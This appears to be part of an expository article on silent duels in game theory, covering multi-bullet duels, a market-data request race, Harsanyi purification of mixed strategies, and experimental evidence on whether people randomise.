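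The advantage of a second bullet also depends on whether the player who has it can retreat. *A Two-Versus-One Silent Duel with Equal Accuracy Functions Under Arbitrary Motion* (Kurisu, 2004) lets the player with two bullets advance and retreat while the opponent stands still. After missing twice, that player can escape to a distance from which the opponent can't hit. This makes it worthwhile to fire both bullets together about 42% of the time, when each has a success probability between 0.203 and 0.311. Otherwise the player fires the first bullet when its success probability is between 0.311 and 0.526, and the second later. The expected score rises to 0.364, which is equivalent to 68% of the prize.

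### A race for market data

Kun became interested in Restrepo's solution because of a colleague's problem. A government agency releases market data each day at an uncertain time around 6 a.m., and whoever gets it first can profit. A request made too early gets no data, and anyone who makes more than six requests in a minute loses access for 12 hours. Kun treats each request as a silent shot whose chance of success is the probability that the agency has already released the data.

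If the release is equally likely at any moment in one particular minute, Restrepo's solution for two equal players with six attempts each gives this schedule:

| Request | Seconds into the minute |
|---|---|
| First | 4.6 to 5.5 |
| Second | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| Third | 6.7 to 8.6 |
| Fourth | 8.6 to 12 |
| Fifth | 12 to 20 |
| Sixth | 20 to 60 |

The main problem with this schedule is that the requests don't succeed or fail independently. If a request fails at 18 seconds, the data wasn't out by then. A request at 24 seconds then has a 1 in 7 chance of success, because 6 of the remaining 42 seconds have passed. The duel's formula would give it a 40% chance.

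Over the whole minute, treating the requests as independent gives a trader who follows the schedule a 77% chance of getting the data. The actual chance is 50%, because the trader gets the data only if the agency releases it before the sixth request. The first five requests can get the data sooner, but they don't make the trader more likely to get it at all. The two traders also tend to fail together, like the two publishers waiting for the same author to become ready.

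The race also has many competitors, whom Kun suggests treating as one opponent with more requests. But a single opponent would coordinate its requests, while real rivals also compete with each other. Restrepo's theorem doesn't cover a race among many rivals, and Alpern and Howard note that most extensions of the duel, including those with many bullets, still have only two players.

A trader who fails six times can try again in the next minute, and one who gets the data second may still find it useful. In the duel, a player who runs out of attempts gets no more, and only the first success counts.

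## Do people randomise, and does the theory need them to?

People don't seem to choose research projects by tossing coins. Gross and Bergstrom raise this objection to their own model of scientific competition and call it a common criticism of mixed strategies. Even in theory, a player gains nothing by randomising if the opponent already randomises in the equilibrium proportions.

One reply is that randomising protects a player from a rival who can predict them. Another is that players may each make a fixed choice that looks random to their rivals.

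### Protection from a rival who can predict

In the classical duel, the density guarantees half the prize and the best fixed choice only 41.4%, so a player who fears that the opponent knows their habits can secure another 8.6% of the prize by randomising. Anything the opponent can't foresee can supply the randomness, such as the seconds showing on a watch. At 15 seconds past the minute, u = 0.25, and the earlier formula p = 1/√(9 − 8u) gives a success probability of 0.378.

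This is a good reason for a careful player to randomise, but it isn't evidence that people do. The reason also depends on a coin toss deciding the winner when both players fail. If neither player wins in that case, as in Gross and Bergstrom's main model, the equilibrium strategy no longer offers the same protection.

With two players and no award, each expects 0.414 of a prize in equilibrium. If one uses the equilibrium density and the other always chooses 0.414, the riskiest level in the range, the first player wins only by succeeding when the other fails. The probability of this is 0.586 × 0.586, or about 0.343. The other player still expects 0.414 of a prize, and so loses nothing by always choosing the riskiest level.

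A player who wants to guarantee 0.414 under this rule should use a different strategy, the one found earlier for a challenger whose rival keeps the prize after a joint failure. A player using it chooses certainty 29% of the time. But if both players used it, they wouldn't be in equilibrium, because either could expect 0.586 by switching to a level just short of certainty. So scientists in the no-award contest can't defend the equilibrium mixture as the safest strategy.

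### Fixed choices that look random

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi published a different reply, in which each player's payoffs differ slightly from everyone else's in a way only that player knows. One researcher might enjoy making a discovery a little more than another does, whether or not it wins a prize. Each player then has a single best choice and makes it without randomising, but a rival who doesn't know the player's tastes still has to allow for a range of choices.

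By Harsanyi's *purification theorem*, the spread of choices approaches the mixed equilibrium of the game in which everyone has the same payoffs as these private differences shrink to zero. Gross and Bergstrom therefore interpret their equilibrium as the distribution of fixed choices among researchers who differ in small ways.

They illustrate the theorem with the earlier contest between a safe project and a gamble, with no award if both players fail. If the gamble has a 0.55 probability of success, each player chooses the safe project about 51% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium.

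In the altered version, a player's gamble succeeds with probability 0.55 + εt. Each player has their own t, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and doesn't know the other's. The constant ε sets how much their chances of success can differ. If ε = 0.01, one player's gamble might have a 55.2% chance of success and the other's 55.9%.

Suppose the rival plays safe whenever their t is below some cut-off c. A player's expected winnings from gambling rise with their own t, while their expected winnings from playing safe don't depend on it. So the player should also use a cut-off, and in the symmetric equilibrium both use the same one. For ε = 0.01, it is about 0.441, which we can check as follows:

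1. The rival plays safe with probability 0.441 and gambles with probability 0.559. Only rivals with a t above the cut-off gamble, so their gambles succeed with an average probability of 0.557.
2. Playing safe wins if the rival gambles and fails, and half the time if the rival also plays safe. This is worth 0.559 × 0.443 + 0.441/2, or about 0.468.
3. A successful gamble wins unless the rival's gamble also succeeds and the rival wins the draw. It therefore wins with probability 1 − (0.559 × 0.557)/2, or about 0.844.
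4. Gambling is better than playing safe if the player's own gamble succeeds with a probability above about 0.5544. A player exactly at the cut-off has this probability.

Neither player randomises, but each faces a rival who plays safe 44% of the time. If fewer players played safe, those who gambled would face other gamblers more often, and players near the cut-off would do better to play safe. The next table, calculated from the same equation, shows how the proportion who play safe changes as the players become more alike.

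| ε | Gamble's chance of success | Share who play safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% to 60% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 55% to 56% | 44% |
| 0.001 | 55% to 55.1% | 49.9% |
| Limit as ε shrinks to 0 | 55% | 50.6% |

The first row is far from the limit mainly because the private term can only improve the gamble. If the chances ran from 52.5% to 57.5% instead, with an average of 55%, about 47% would play safe. So the mixed equilibrium can be a fair description even when the differences between players are not tiny.

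A more serious worry is that the players gain little by choosing correctly. With ε = 0.01, the player with the worst gamble gains only about 0.004 of a prize by playing safe, and the player with the best gamble gains about 0.005 by gambling. Harsanyi's theorem explains how perfectly accurate players could produce the right proportions without randomising, but real researchers might not notice such small advantages.

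### From two options to the full duel

The theorem covers games in which each player has a finite list of choices, but players in the full contest can choose any success probability. Gross and Bergstrom answer that we can apply the theorem to a grid of probabilities as fine as we like, and that no researcher can set a project's chance of success with infinite precision. The grid must be fine because a coarse one can make a fixed choice safe, as in the dice duel.

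We can also drop the grid for the classical duel. Suppose any success, whether or not it wins, gives a player private pleasure worth a fraction εu of the prize, where u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Players who enjoy success more gain more from a safer attempt, so p rises with u. If F(p) is the share of players who choose p or lower, a player who chooses p must have u = F(p).

As in the original duel, the loss from falling behind more of the opponent's attempts, on the left below, must equal the gain from succeeding more often, on the right:

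p² f(p) = 1 − S(p) − φ/2 + εF(p).

Here S(p) is again the chance that the opponent succeeds with a riskier attempt, φ is the chance that the opponent fails, and the last term is the private pleasure. As ε shrinks, that term disappears and the density approaches 1/(4p³). A player with a given u then chooses approximately

p = 1/√(9 − 8u).

A randomising player applies this formula to a random number. In the purified duel, the player's taste replaces the random number. A player with the median taste chooses about 0.447, and one who enjoys success more than 90% of players do chooses about 0.745.

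The argument only works if rivals can't find out each other's tastes. An opponent who knew that a player's u was 0.5 would choose slightly less than 0.447 and win whenever both succeeded. Players with stable tastes who met repeatedly would reveal those tastes, because each would make the same choice every time. Purification is therefore more convincing for a job market in which strangers compete once than for a laboratory in which the same two people play hundreds of duels.

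### Duels in the laboratory

Amnon Rapoport, James Kahan and W. E. Stein published an experiment on silent duels in 1973. As Alpern and Howard describe it, ten pairs of subjects played duels in which both players were equally accurate, and the experimenters varied the number of bullets each player had.

In *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Unequal Power Between Opponents*, Kahan and Rapoport (1975) went on to study noisy duels between players of unequal accuracy. Ten pairs of men each played 256 duels over two computer-controlled sessions, with different accuracy functions and numbers of bullets. Rapoport's *Experimental Studies of Interactive Decisions* (1990) includes three papers on timing, one about "probabilistic duels".

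Colman's *Abstract and Lifelike Experimental Games* (1979) reviews four studies by this group, covering 34 duels. Across them, the subjects' average firing times had a correlation of 0.959 with the equilibrium times. The experimenters concluded that game theory predicts behaviour in duels extremely well, although subjects seemed to find duels that require randomising somewhat harder.

But a correlation between averages is very weak evidence about whether people randomise. In the one-bullet silent duel, a player who always fires at 1/2 matches the equilibrium average, but an opponent can easily beat them by firing just before that. The correlation would also stay the same if everyone fired too early by the same amount in every duel.

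Subjects could even match the silent averages by treating the duel as a noisy one. With one bullet each, the noisy duel's plan to fire at 1/2 gives the right average. With two bullets each, players in the noisy duel plan to fire the first at 1/4, because a miss there leaves them with one bullet against two and an expected score of −1/3, and

1/4 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.

In the silent duel, the average success probability for the first of two bullets is also 1/4. So if subjects fire earlier when they have more bullets, their averages may fit both solutions whether or not they understand why silence calls for a random choice. Colman's figure also combines silent and noisy duels, so we can't tell from it how well the silent ones fit on their own.

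Later experiments on timing have used other games. *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions* (Ruffle and Volij, 2012) reports an experiment in which pairs played a series of duels. The equilibrium in these duels is a fixed rule, to fire once the two players' chances of success add up to more than 1. Even so, players did not always follow it. *How Task Familiarity and Cognitive Predispositions Impact Behavior in a Security Game* (Grossklags and Reitter, 2014) studies decisions such as when to check a computer's log files for intruders. Neither experiment tests the silent duel's density.

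### Whether people can mix their choices

Simpler games offer more direct evidence. Colman reviews some two dozen experiments on two-player zero-sum games in which the equilibrium requires randomising. In most, each player chose repeatedly between two or three options. Colman calls the results confusing and contradictory, and finds that subjects in most of the better-controlled studies strayed far from the equilibrium proportions.

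Two experiments with computer opponents got different results. In 1967, Messick had 42 subjects each play 150 rounds against a computer that used either the equilibrium mixture or one of two others. The subjects didn't move towards the equilibrium or learn to take full advantage of the computer when it played badly. In a similar experiment in 1972, with 32 students and 200 rounds, Fox found that the students gradually learned to do both.

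In 1967, Kaufman and Lamb tested whether people want help with randomising. They gave eight volunteers a roulette-like wheel, which the volunteers could divide into two parts in any proportion and spin to make their choice. The volunteers used the wheel less as they gained practice, and they didn't choose at random with a fixed probability.

In an earlier experiment, Kaufman and Becker asked 20 students how they would divide 100 choices between two options, so the students didn't have to produce random choices themselves. Most found the equilibrium proportions in at least one of five games, but they generally did worse when those proportions were further from an even split. If the same is true of the silent duel, people may have trouble with its density, which is heavily weighted towards risky attempts.

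A player who departs from the equilibrium isn't always making a mistake. Colman points out that in a game with two options each and no safe fixed choice, a player facing an opponent who uses the equilibrium mixture expects the same payoff whatever they do. Subjects in some of these experiments therefore had no better strategy to learn. A silent duel against a computer that used the equilibrium density would have the same problem, because any habit that avoided levels below 1/3 would give the same expected payoff.

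### What would count as a test

The equilibrium predicts that when a player faces the same opponent many times, the player's choices will follow the density and each choice will be independent of earlier ones. A player whose choices follow the density exactly can still be easy to beat if the opponent can predict each choice from earlier ones.

Suppose a player's choices follow the density overall, but choices below the median of 0.447 always alternate with choices above it. An opponent who notices can choose certainty when a risky attempt is due, earning an expected 0.236, and choose 0.447 when a safer attempt is due, earning an expected 0.106. The average is 0.171, almost the same as the 0.172 the opponent could earn against a player who always chose 0.414. Alternating therefore gives up nearly all the protection of randomising, even though a test of the overall distribution would not detect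 the pattern.

An experiment on the silent duel therefore needs to record the order of each player's choices as well as their averages. It also needs opponents who can exploit a pattern, so that predictable players lose. Kaufman and Becker's method could show whether people fail because they don't know the right proportions or because they have trouble producing a random sequence. People who can divide 100 attempts sensibly among the levels, but choose predictably from one duel to the next, have the second problem.

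Testing purification requires a different experiment, in which many strangers each play once. Among 400 people in the classical duel, about 200 should choose a p below 0.447 and about 28 a p above 0.8, whether they randomise or follow their tastes. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters could have everyone play again against new strangers, without revealing anyone's earlier choices. People with stable tastes would choose much the same p again, while people who randomised would often choose a very different one.
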